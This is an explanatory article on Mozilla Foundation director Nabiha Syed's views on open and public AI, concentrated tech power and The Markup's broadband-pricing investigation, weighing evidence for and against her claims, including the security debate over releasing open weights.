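# Nabiha Syed on open AI, public-interest technology and concentrated power

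## From media law and The Markup to the Mozilla Foundation

Nabiha Syed is an American media lawyer and the executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. She argues that people outside a handful of large companies should be able to inspect artificial intelligence, build it for their own purposes and refuse it, and that those companies should answer to the public for what they make. Before joining Mozilla in July 2024, she ran The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated technology companies by collecting its own data.

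Syed has set out her views most fully in a May 2024 essay, "Why I'm Joining Mozilla as Executive Director", and two long interviews. In the essay, she presents her whole career as a question about whether technology uplifts or stifles human agency. Alix Dunn, host of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, interviewed her in October 2025 about her first year at the Foundation, and Hala Hanna of MIT Solve, a programme that supports social entrepreneurs, interviewed her in 2026. Both interviewers say they admire her, and they hardly challenge her accounts of past successes, some of which need checking.

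As a law student at Yale, Syed and a few friends started a clinic that gave freelance journalists legal help. She calls it the country's first media law clinic. *Nabiha Syed*, a profile on the business directory The Org, identifies it as the Media Freedom and Information Access clinic and dates it to 2009. She held the First Amendment Fellowship at the New York Times, worked at a law firm and then became BuzzFeed's first newsroom lawyer. The Mozilla Foundation's (2024) announcement of her appointment credits her with successfully defending the lawsuits over the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Donald Trump and Russia that BuzzFeed published in 2017.

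In her introduction, Hanna also says that Syed advised on the publication of both the dossier and the files on US surveillance that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Syed's own essay is less specific about Snowden. She mentions the disclosures and a trip to Guantánamo Bay as occasions when her work confronted surveillance, including surveillance of her own religious community. The Foundation's announcement supports the account of her work on the Steele litigation, but the claim that she advised on the Snowden files rests on Hanna's opening remarks as host.

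Syed took over the Foundation's programmes on 1 July 2024, according to Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, in Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era*. The programmes cost about $30 million a year, and she began with more than 100 staff, a number that layoffs reduced within months. A recent job notice leaves a small doubt about her title. Jobmeerkat's *VP, Mozilla Studio* (2026), dated 13 November, advertises a post at the Foundation "reporting to the CEO". The notice doesn't name the CEO, and Jobmeerkat warns that it extracts such details automatically. In late November Mozilla still listed Syed as executive director, and the chief executives on the same page run other Mozilla organisations, so "CEO" may just be a loose term for her post.

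### The internet-pricing investigation

The Markup practised algorithmic accountability journalism, in which reporters gather and analyse data to show what automated systems do to people. Its motto, as Hanna quotes it, was "Big tech is watching you. We are watching big tech." According to its own award entry in Online Journalism Awards' *The Markup*, the newsroom wrote custom software, consulted statisticians and made hundreds of phone calls for its work on internet access.

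The reporters Aaron Sankin and Leon Yin carried out the investigation that Syed chose to describe to Hanna. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022) explains the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The investigation started with "tier flattening", where a provider charges households the same monthly price however slow the connection it offers them. An advocacy group, the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, had accused AT&T and Verizon of this in 2018, based on the companies' marketing materials. Sankin and Yin wanted to see the actual offers for individual addresses and find out who lived in the areas that got the bad ones.

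The reporters first typed random addresses into the websites of the largest providers to see which ones charged the same price for different speeds. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink did, and so did EarthLink, which they added later. Comcast did not, and Charter's offers were all fast, so they left both out.

Each provider's website has a lookup tool that returns a speed and a price for any address. Using a technique from a 2020 Princeton study, the reporters found the programming interface behind each tool and wrote four programs to query these interfaces directly. They assembled more than 12 million addresses from open datasets and placed each in its census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. Then they queried addresses at random until they had results for a tenth of those in every block group. They sent about 1.6 million queries between April and October 2022. About 455,000 of the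 addresses had no service from the provider queried, which left 1,151,430 offers in 45 cities.

From each address they took the cheapest plan. They classed it as slow if it ran below 25 megabits per second, the federal floor for "broadband" at the time, and as "blazing" at 200 or more. A slow connection at the standard price was a "worst deal". Within each city they compared the share of worst deals in three ways:

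- between the lowest and highest quarters of addresses by neighbourhood income;
- between the quarters with the smallest and largest shares of non-Hispanic White residents;
- between areas that federal mortgage maps of the 1930s had graded "hazardous" (the origin of the word "redlining") and areas with the top two grades.

They treated a gap of five percentage points or more as a disparity. On statisticians' advice, they did not rely on significance tests, because offers at different addresses are not independent of each other.

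The analysis covered 848,618 offers in 38 cities, excluding places where a provider offered nearly everyone the same speed. Lower-income areas got the worst deals more often in 92 percent of those cities. The racial gap appeared in 66 percent of the 32 cities diverse enough to test, and redlined areas did worse in all 22 cities with digitised maps. In Kansas City, Missouri, AT&T offered slow service for $55 a month to 54 percent of addresses in lower-income areas and to 11 percent in upper-income ones. CenturyLink charged $50 for speeds ranging from 0.5 to 200 megabits per second, a 400-fold difference in the price per megabit.

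AT&T had already told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, that household density determines where it lays fibre, and that fewer people in poorer areas sign up. So the reporters ran a logistic regression to estimate the chance of a slow offer after adjusting for population density, the number of competitors and the local rate of broadband adoption. The income gap remained in 26 of the 38 cities, but the racial gap remained in only 10 of 32. The income finding is therefore much stronger, and The Markup's summary, that all three kinds of neighbourhood still fared worse in "the vast majority of cities", is too strong for race. The adjustment may also hide part of the income gap, because adoption rates did the most to shrink it in nearly half the cases, and people may well decline broadband because the offer is bad.

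The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. They recorded advertised speeds but did not measure the speeds customers received. They could not test every business reason for leaving a neighbourhood on old wiring. An AT&T spokesperson called the analysis "fundamentally flawed".

Syed told Hanna that reporters collected over a million internet offers in 45 cities and found some of the worst deals in lower-income and less-White neighbourhoods. Her numbers are right for the full collection, but the finding rests on a smaller set of about 849,000 offers in 38 cities. The Markup's *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet* (2023) reports the two separately. She also said that the newsroom opened its methods so that others could investigate their own neighbourhoods. More than a dozen newsrooms used the data and guidance, including Outlier Media in Detroit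 and Sahan Journal in Minneapolis, according to Online Journalism Awards' *How The Markup Mapped Outdated Infrastructure to Disparities in Internet Pricing* (2024).

### What Los Angeles did

She also claims that, after residents took the matter to the city council, Los Angeles became the first city to outlaw discriminatory internet pricing. Her wording closely follows the headline of The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024). The article attributes the "first" to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group that had signed a letter urging the council to act. Broadband Breakfast's *Los Angeles Passes Resolution Banning Digital Redlining by ISPs* (2024) more cautiously describes Los Angeles as "one of the first cities" to do so.

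The word "outlaw" is the weaker part of the claim. On 24 January 2024 the council voted 13–0 for a motion by Councilmember Marqueece Harris-Dawson that sought to update city law, according to KFI AM 640's wire report *LA City Council Moves to Improve Internet Access Equity* (2024). The council told the city's civil rights department to inform residents, track complaints and arrange to forward them to the FCC. LAist's *Los Angeles Cracks Down On 'Digital Discrimination' By Internet Service Providers* called the measure an ordinance but reported no "specific timeline" for the new policy on investigating complaints.

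Two years later there is little sign of a ban. LA Civil Rights' *Department Overview* (2026), revised in June, lists the department's enforcement areas as commerce, education, employment and housing, and does not mention internet service. A complaint about a provider might fit under commerce, where the law already covers race and source of income. The city did create some way to report digital discrimination. Romero (2025), in *The Road to Broadband for All*, surveyed 85 people in Los Angeles, mostly online, and found that 44 percent knew about this reporting option, though 61 percent could not confidently say what digital discrimination was.

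The federal support is also gone. The council had asked officials to consider the FCC's definition, under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of the company's intent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court struck down the FCC rule on 6 May 2026, holding that the agency had no authority to prohibit unintentional discrimination. The judgment concerns the FCC's powers, so Los Angeles may still be able to write such a definition into its own law.

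The Markup played a modest part in this. Digital Equity LA, a coalition of 70 organisations, cited the newsroom in its letter to the council, along with studies by the California Community Foundation and the University of California at Santa Barbara. The Markup had found that AT&T was 21 percentage points more likely to offer slow service in the poorest areas of Los Angeles than in the richest. But Sankin and Yin had left out Charter, the dominant provider there, and the evidence against Charter came from the foundation's much smaller study of 165 addresses. Local groups had been documenting the problem since 2022, and they ran the campaign.

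### Blacklight and the claims of impact

The Markup also made tools for readers. Blacklight is a web page where anyone can enter a site's address and see which trackers it loads, including those that follow visitors to other sites. In her essay, Syed uses it as her example of journalism people can act on, since a reader who sees the trackers can decide whether to stay on the site.

Her official biography makes the larger claims that Congress referred to The Markup's approach 21 times under her leadership and that the approach inspired dozens of class action lawsuits. Mozilla publishes these claims without listing the references or naming any of the cases. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Nabiha Syed* and ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Nabiha Syed* repeat them in nearly the same words, so the three pages amount to one source. The claims may well be true, but "inspired" would be hard to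 prove even with the court papers, because lawyers often have several reasons to sue.

### Newsrooms and generative AI

Syed has doubts about how publishers are approaching generative AI (software that produces text or images on request), but not out of a dislike of machines, since she ran a newsroom that depended on automation. On *Computer Says Maybe* she described the industry's reaction as "FOMO on steroids" (FOMO is the fear of missing out), referring more to the business side than to reporters. Publishers had been slow to see what the internet would do to their revenue, had thought they could resist it, and resolved not to be caught out again. She does not blame them for wanting to experiment, but she objects when they go from experimenting to applying the tools, championing them and telling everyone else that adoption is inevitable.

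Her reading of motives is plausible, but she offered it as armchair psychology and named no publisher or failed project to support it.

Her alternative comes from work with nonprofits. At a session meant to teach a group of them to use AI, she declined to recommend any tool and asked them to work out, with the people they serve, where the friction in their organisation lay. She would have liked the whole field to start with a readiness check, covering whether an organisation has usable data and whether a spreadsheet would solve the problem. She argues that even a group that then decided against AI would have gained from the exercise.

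An editor could reply that people find out what a tool can do by using it. A newsroom that studies its needs first will list the problems it already recognises and may miss those it never thought could be solved. A short trial costs little, whereas publishers never recovered the revenue they lost to the internet. Syed partly agrees, saying in the same interview that people with room to experiment "might just surprise you". Dunn raised a cost that a trial can hide. She said Salesforce gave nonprofits free database tools and began charging some years later, when the nonprofits had come to depend on them.

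The internet-pricing investigation fits Syed's order of work, because Sankin and Yin had a question before they wrote any software. But they already had the skills to write it, and people get those skills by trying things. Syed's argument is strong against long contracts and against publishing machine-written copy because rivals do, but it has little force against letting reporters try the tools.

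### Before and after the harm

In the same interview, she said she moved on from law and journalism because both are "ex post" interventions. A lawyer looks for a remedy after something bad has happened, and a reporter uncovers what is already under way. She acknowledged that lawyers can sue proactively, but said the work is still "almost always after the fact". She wanted to work "ex ante", by building technology with people in mind from the start.

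The Los Angeles case supports Syed's argument. The disparities existed before anyone counted them in 2022, the council acted in 2024, and in 2026 the city's civil rights department still did not list internet service among its enforcement areas. But building first requires the builder to foresee the harm, and Syed admits that she never expected people to use chatbots as therapists. She says a psychologist might have, and that companies should have such people try a product before they release it. That would catch some surprises and miss others, so somebody still has to do the work she left. She accepts this, and the Foundation funds people who work on reducing harm, which she calls "necessary but insufficient".

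At Mozilla, Syed joined an organisation that both campaigns and builds technology. The Mozilla Foundation, the group's charitable arm, owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and has its own chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo. Surman, as president, works across the whole group, which also includes a venture fund and the company behind the Thunderbird email program. The organisations operate with considerable independence, so statements by Surman or the Corporation are not Syed's.

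Firefox is open source, so anyone may read, use, change and share its code. The term is harder to apply to AI because a model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, as well as on code. Many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but keep the training data and code private. Users can run and adapt such a model without the developer's permission but may be unable to find out how it was trained or on what data. Mozilla uses the broader term "public AI" for data, computing capacity and tools that are accessible and accountable to the public. One example is Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings from volunteers in more than 300 languages.

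## Syed's case for open AI and against control by a few companies

Syed's argument about AI and power is spread across her 2024 essay and the two interviews. It has five steps, some much better supported than others.

### The argument in five steps

In her 2026 interview with MIT Solve, Syed said that a 19-year-old today has learned that the innovators are Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that everyone else uses what they build. She wants people to start by rejecting that premise: "Everyone is an innovator." She had made a similar case about the web in her essay, writing that nobody needs permission to make something on the internet. Her belief comes from learning to code by reading other people's source code to improve her MySpace page. On Computer Says Maybe, however, she recalled a young activist telling her that the activist's generation had never known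 such an internet, and admitted that her own dream was "nostalgic in its origin".

On the same podcast, in October 2025, Syed said people are told that there are "naysayers" and "real innovators", and that monopolistic companies keep this division going "because the binary serves them". It lets them dismiss critics as people who build nothing. Syed sees a large group in between, made up of small businesses, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain code because they enjoy it. She also sees good criticism as instructions for builders, because a researcher who documents a harm has described a problem they can try to solve.

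She named no company that does this, and the politics of AI are more complicated than she suggests. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), reports that Amodei, one of her anointed innovators, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Amodei builds AI himself, and he was warning about models that compete with his own. Dominant companies can gain from alarm as well as from enthusiasm if people treat them as the only competent judges of risk.

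Her third step, also from the podcast, is that when an industry believes "bigger is best", the fastest way to grow is through manipulation and "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. She said that founders who go through Y Combinator, a startup programme, learn one definition of success, and that taking the money then commits them to it. She contrasted this with the local dry cleaner, a good business that does not aim to dominate the world, and with her own measure of success, product-community fit. In 2026 she added a test for lock-in, which is whether a company lets people leave its platform and take their data with them.

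The incentive is real, but the comparison to a dry cleaner fits some parts of AI poorly. A dry cleaner can do excellent work for a few hundred customers, while the developer of a leading model has to spend heavily before it has any. Turning down scale is therefore realistic for people who build things with models, but much less so for people who train the best ones.

Syed then predicts that concentrated power will not last. In 2025 she said that power held by a few is strong for a while but "ultimately gets brittle", and that "the many does beat the money every time". She also fears the collapse, and mentioned 1789, the year of the French Revolution. This is the weakest step in her case, because she gave no timescale and no example from technology, and a company that dominates for thirty years has had most of its influence by the time it falls. Mozilla's president gives a more concrete example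 in *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026), where he wrote that governments and companies abroad were alarmed when the US government suspended access to Mythos, an Anthropic model. But in that case the people who depended on the supplier were the vulnerable ones, which is a good reason to want an alternative but does not show that the supplier's power will crumble.

The last step in Syed's argument, from 2026, is the case for openness itself. When nobody knows what a technology will do, she would rather watch it closely than ban it, as some people want to. She thinks this requires "open, auditable systems" that people can correct and change. She also told Hanna that nobody should have to go through a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) or a "hyperscaler" (a company that runs enormous data centres). Using ChatGPT for everything, she said, is "like using a crane to pick up a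 pencil".

Most models called "open" allow only part of this audit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders who find a fault in such a model therefore can't trace it back to the data. Some models are more fully open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several whose developers also publish data and code, including Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Even with these models, people can retrain their own copies but can't repair the copies that others hold.

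### The browser analogy

Syed told Hanna that Firefox was a rejection of the idea that people had to reach the internet through Netscape Navigator or Microsoft's Internet Explorer. She was wrong about Netscape, because Firefox grew out of code that Netscape released in 1998. Mozilla's *State of Mozilla 2025* names only Microsoft, which it says controlled 95 percent of browsers 25 years ago.

The comparison works well for running a model. People can now install a capable model on an ordinary computer, just as they could install Firefox without Microsoft's consent. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models' performance within a year or less. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below the leader on a widely used index of ability, and the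 best that runs on one server 10 points below. Such models are good enough for many local jobs. Krikorian's introduction to Mozilla's report describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal.

Using open models is still harder than installing a browser. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers and found that 79 percent used open models, but Mozilla reported in July that only 51 percent had put them into a working product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Among developers, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle, 23 percent named the complexity of deployment and only 17 percent named the quality of the models.

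The comparison with Firefox doesn't hold for training a model. Volunteers could improve Firefox because different people can write separate parts of a browser's code. A model's parameters are produced by one long, expensive computation, so volunteers can't contribute small pieces in the same way. Communities that adapt an open model therefore usually start with one that a well-funded developer chose to give away. Mozilla partly concedes this in its 2025 text, where it calls today's concentration "far more insidious" than Microsoft's, because a few companies want the hardware, data, energy and infrastructure as well as the software.

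The later history of browsers also complicates Syed's case. Firefox helped break Microsoft's hold on the market, but then Google, another very large company, overtook both Firefox and Internet Explorer with Chrome, which it built largely on open-source code.

### ChatGPT and the principle of restraint

On the podcast Syed praised open source, citing the programmers' saying that with many eyes all bugs are shallow, meaning that if enough people look at a program, someone will spot each fault. Minutes earlier she had criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without enough testing. Dunn had mentioned Altman's remark that he needed to see how society would engage with the technology. Syed had some sympathy, since no one can foresee every use, but she called some testing "table stakes". She said a company with that much money could have run focus groups around the world, let research labs try the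 system and asked outsiders to attack it, perhaps for five years. She argued that "restraint is also a design principle" and likened a careless release to giving everyone nuclear or biological weapons and waiting to see how they used them.

ChatGPT's public release put more eyes on it than any test programme could have, which creates a tension in Syed's argument. Syed answered that she wanted a version of "many eyes" that did not mean "open it all up and let's go". So she wants a wide range of people to examine the product before the public relies on it.

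Staged outside testing reconciles the two positions in ChatGPT's case. A company can admit a few hundred testers, then some research labs, then a city or a country, and stop at any point. But if the company chooses the testers, a few people again decide who may examine the technology, which is what Syed objects to at the start of her argument. A five-year trial begun in late 2022 would still be running today, and only OpenAI and the testers it chose would have access. Independent selection and a much shorter trial would resolve most of these problems, though some uses would still appear only once millions of people had access.

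The reconciliation is harder with open weights. OpenAI could change ChatGPT the day after its release, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) cannot change the copies people have downloaded, so all the restraint has to come before publication. Open developers would therefore have to do more than OpenAI to follow Syed's principle. The principle leads towards something like the scheme that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes, in which developers would open a model in tiers, and only as far as a rigorous assessment shows to be safe. Syed has not said whether she would accept such a scheme.

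### Whether openness disperses power

Critics who share Syed's dislike of concentrated power have doubted her remedy. In their 2023 paper *Open (for Business)*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that people were projecting the promises of open-source software onto a different kind of technology. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they wrote that AI depends on expensive, specialised resources that a few large technology companies control. A free model does not come with the chips needed to serve it to a million people, or the data and staff needed to improve it. Large companies can also benefit from openness. In AI Now Institute's *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI*, Myers West gives the example of IBM, which invested a billion dollars in an open-source operating system.

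Since then open models have become very good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

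Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, and of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who works for a firm that serves open models, judges the labs' internal systems to be far ahead and thinks the lead is probably growing.

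Even if the gap closed completely, the dispute would remain, because only a few companies make the leading open models, and most of them are large. Lambert lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as the main ones. Amazon, which leads among American open models, is one of the hyperscalers that Syed wants people to be able to avoid. According to Mozilla's report, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

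Moonshot's experience in July 2026 supports both sides. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Widder et al. would expect the owners of data centres to benefit. But Moonshot also gave up any chance of being the only company to sell access to its model, which closed developers do not have to do.

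Krikorian says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4 percent of the revenue. That matters for the next generation of models because Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. A developer that earns little from its open models needs another source of funds or another reason to publish them, and it can stop publishing them.

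Krikorian also thinks the contest has moved to what he calls the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and do. A company can lock customers in through the harness even if the model is free. He advises developers to store an AI system's accumulated memory in formats they can move, and to keep a second model ready for use. His argument applies Syed's lock-in test to AI and makes her case stronger than an appeal to open weights alone would.

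On this evidence, openness spreads the use of AI much more than it spreads the ability to make leading models. It still shifts power, because someone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the machines to run it can keep using it whatever Moonshot or a government later decides, and closed suppliers have to consider that their customers could leave. For the small community projects that Syed calls human-scale AI, a lag of some months hardly matters. Her larger hope, that people outside a few companies will decide where the technology goes, requires more than published weights. A 2024 workshop that Mozilla helped to organise reached the same conclusion, and Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* calls for wider access to data and computing power too.

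### Whether released weights are too dangerous

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels give the main objection to open weights, which is that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Users can remove its safeguards, sometimes by accident, by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). Licences offer little protection. Chinese users, for example, allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence forbade. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety while the models kept improving.

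In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Centre for Future Generations accepts that having "many eyes" on the code generally improves security in ordinary open-source software. But it argues that with open weights, the people who inspect a model can also easily remove its protections, and the developer cannot send out a fix that everyone will install.

Evidence from October 2026 shows that this problem affects Mozilla's own browser, Firefox. Open-source developers often publish a security fix in their public code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was broken. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at about $1,000 per release. A closed model could probably do the same work, but its owner could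 watch for such requests and block the account. Mozilla can shorten the delay between fix and update, but neither it nor Z.ai can take GLM-5.3 away from someone who has downloaded it.

Together with the six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity, this makes a strong case. The lag implies that defenders have roughly half a year after a new offensive ability appears in a closed model before anyone can run something similar without supervision. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise warns that open AI is spreading among malicious groups faster than policy is responding.

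Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access protects less than it seems to. It exists only in a company's contract with its customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Most developers of the strongest open models work beyond the US government's reach, and two million open models are already online. The limit on the government's reach is a good argument against restrictions by one country acting alone. The point about customers is weaker, because a criminal who has no open model good enough for the job must become some company's customer, and can then be caught. Publishing a much stronger model could still make a difference, even with so many already online.

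In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), Surman makes a different defence, arguing that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including safeguards, moderation and the setting where people use it. That is right for a hospital or a school, but an attacker who downloads the weights builds the surrounding system himself and leaves the safeguards out.

Mozilla also signed a July 2026 open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that wide access lets more researchers find weaknesses and develop protections. This is the best of the replies, because outsiders need real access to study a model, though what they learn will protect the next release better than it protects copies already in circulation. Some participants in the 2024 workshop pointed out that many of the harms people had feared from the leak of Meta's Llama models never happened,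 but those models were far weaker than GLM-5.3.

Few of the main parties now want a simple ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading closed developer, and Nvidia, the letter's best-known backer, both oppose one. The remaining disagreement is over who should test a powerful model before its developer publishes the weights, and which results should stop the release.

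Syed does not address that question in her essay or in either interview, and Krikorian and Surman were not speaking for her in their replies. But one of her answers in 2026 bears on it. Hanna asked her how to decide what people should not build, and suggested foreseeable harm, reversibility, consent and concentration as possible rules. "I think it's all of them," Syed answered. Two of those rules conflict for a powerful open-weight model, because publishing the weights reduces concentration but cannot be reversed. Her preference for watching a new technology closely does not resolve the conflict, because nobody can watch what strangers do with a model on their own computers.

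## Public AI, regulation and limits on chatbots

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a small clinic also needs machines to run it, data to adapt it and staff to maintain it. Public AI is Mozilla's proposal for supplying these. The Foundation published a paper on the idea in September 2024, three months after Syed took over. Its authors included Surman and Nik Marda, then Mozilla's technical lead for AI governance, but not Syed.

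### What Public AI would consist of

Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), which introduces the Mozilla Foundation's paper *Public AI*, argues that AI needs public alternatives, just as buses share the road with private cars, national post offices work alongside couriers, and viewers can switch between public and commercial television. Mozilla wants "a whole parallel AI ecosystem" that runs on non-commercial incentives and is large enough to put pressure on the private one. It reasons that a market pays for profitable uses and neglects others. *Public AI* gives detecting illegal mining and delivering medicines to people's homes as examples of neglected work.

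The Decoder, a technology news site, sums up the three aims. "Public goods" are open resources at every level, from computing power and data to models and tools. "Public orientation" means starting from the needs of people and communities, especially those the market overlooks. "Public use" means prioritising applications that serve the public interest. A speech-recognition tool for a language with few speakers would need all three. Volunteers would record the language for an open dataset, the model would be trained at a subsidised data centre, speakers would say what they wanted the tool for, and a health service might use it to answer calls.

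Mozilla says developers should build open models that can compete with private ones, governments should support data, tools and worker training, and the public should contribute data and use the results. It promised to expand Common Voice, invest in open-source AI and support tools such as llamafile, which runs a model on the user's own computer.

Public AI does not have to belong to the state. Future of Good's *'Activist' tech company Mozilla to push for public AI infrastructure* describes the models as publicly owned, but Tech Brew (2024) reports that Mozilla's plan would also give more access to companies with socially beneficial goals. Such a broad definition helps in finding allies, but it also makes it harder to say who doesn't qualify.

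Money is the larger difficulty. By Mozilla's count in 2024, nonprofit labs had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI, while hundreds of billions were going into private AI. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues agree with Widder and colleagues that open models still need resources only a few organisations can provide, and they want public institutions to provide them.

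Syed has argued for this programme only in general terms. After the Paris summit, she called on governments and companies to invest in the public-interest projects launched there. She does not use the term "Public AI" in either of her long interviews. When Hanna asked where the new technology money entering philanthropy should go, Syed chose entrepreneurs who experiment with the technology and called such gifts "risk capital". She wants donors to ask whether they are equipping the people closest to a problem or increasing their own power. Her approach would cost far less than Mozilla's and could produce many small, useful tools, but it would not pay for the shared computing power that the paper describes as essential.

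### The Paris summit and Current AI

Public-interest AI was one of five themes at the AI Action Summit, which France and India chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The main practical result was Current AI, a new funding partnership. MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) put its launch funding at $400 million and listed the French government, Google, Salesforce and several foundations among the core partners. Current AI promised to widen access to datasets, support open tools and improve the auditing of AI systems. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that makes open tools for moderating content, also launched at the summit, with Mozilla as one of its backers.

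On the first day Syed discussed competition and investment with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection. *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that attended, calls it a "compelling dialogue" but does not report what either of them said. Project Syndicate's programme, *AI Action Summit*, shows they shared the stage with the economist Mariana Mazzucato and Ren Ito of the Japanese company Sakana AI. Hoffman and Syed agreed at least on Current AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Hoffman had signed an open letter asking governments, companies and civil society groups to help create "new global public goods in AI".

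Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good?* (2025) mostly paraphrases Syed's assessment of the Paris AI summit. She welcomes Current AI and ROOST, but adds that nonprofits and activists need a role in making decisions as well as an invitation to attend. In the one direct quotation, she says "it's on government and industry leaders to turn words into action". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration, and that critics faulted it for lacking specifics and any means of enforcement.

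Mozilla's chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, who sat on the summit's steering committee, viewed it much more favorably. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, she called it one of the most positive international gatherings on AI so far. She cited, among other evidence of momentum for open and public AI, €109 billion for computing infrastructure announced by President Emmanuel Macron. According to OpenMined, that was private investment. France's own contribution to Current AI was €100 million, less than a thousandth as much.

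The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, complained of a similar imbalance. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, attended as delegates and strongly supported the French effort to build an open, decentralised alternative. But they expected it to fail unless governments also dealt with a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". Even if a public project produces a good model, it may still have to rent machines from those companies and reach users through their products.

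Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, doubts the idea of public-interest AI. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she says the term usually means helping public institutions build their own AI, using AI to solve social problems, or improving existing systems with better data. In her view, all three amount to giving the public more AI. Better data may also strengthen the companies that public-interest AI is supposed to balance, since they can train on it too. She would rather fund independent audits, public registers of the AI that governments use, unions and lawsuits, and she names The Markup among the newsrooms that do essential work.

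The third criticism came from Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), two McGill University researchers who had belonged to the summit's working group on public-interest AI. In *The Paris AI Summit*, an opinion piece published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argued that the summit's real message was deregulation, and that talk of the public interest had mostly narrowed to data infrastructure for small and medium-sized companies.

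Syed knows these critics well. Birhane thanks her for comments on a draft, and right after the summit Syed joined Birhane and Kak at a live recording of Computer Says Maybe about what people meant by "public interest AI". They differ mainly over priorities. Syed calls work on reducing harm necessary but insufficient, while Birhane thinks building more AI is unlikely to change much for the public unless power also shifts.

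Current AI has so far done little to answer them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported on 20 July that it had "just started spending", seventeen months after its launch. It had commitments of just over $400 million, roughly the sum announced in Paris, against a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who formerly ran Mozilla's AI strategy, wants a "public option" that is free to anyone, like the web. Stanciuc names Google's AI lab DeepMind among the backers. Bdeir says the backers are funders, not investors, so DeepMind cannot expect a financial return. But a funder can still decline to give again, which could make Current AI slow to back work that threatens Google.

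A new fund needs time to hire people and choose projects, so the delay does not prove it has failed. Still, Syed said the commitments made in Paris needed action, and there had been little by July 2026.

### Advice to governments

Syed told Hanna that policymakers keep saying they are behind and must catch up with companies. "Everybody stop, pencils down," she replied. "You're not behind." She said governments can decide what they want and can say so if they think industry is running too far ahead. She advised them not to rush into bad legislation before they understand the technology, and not to learn how it works only from people who stand to profit. Companies may be right, she added, but they have a goal, and officials should weigh what they say accordingly.

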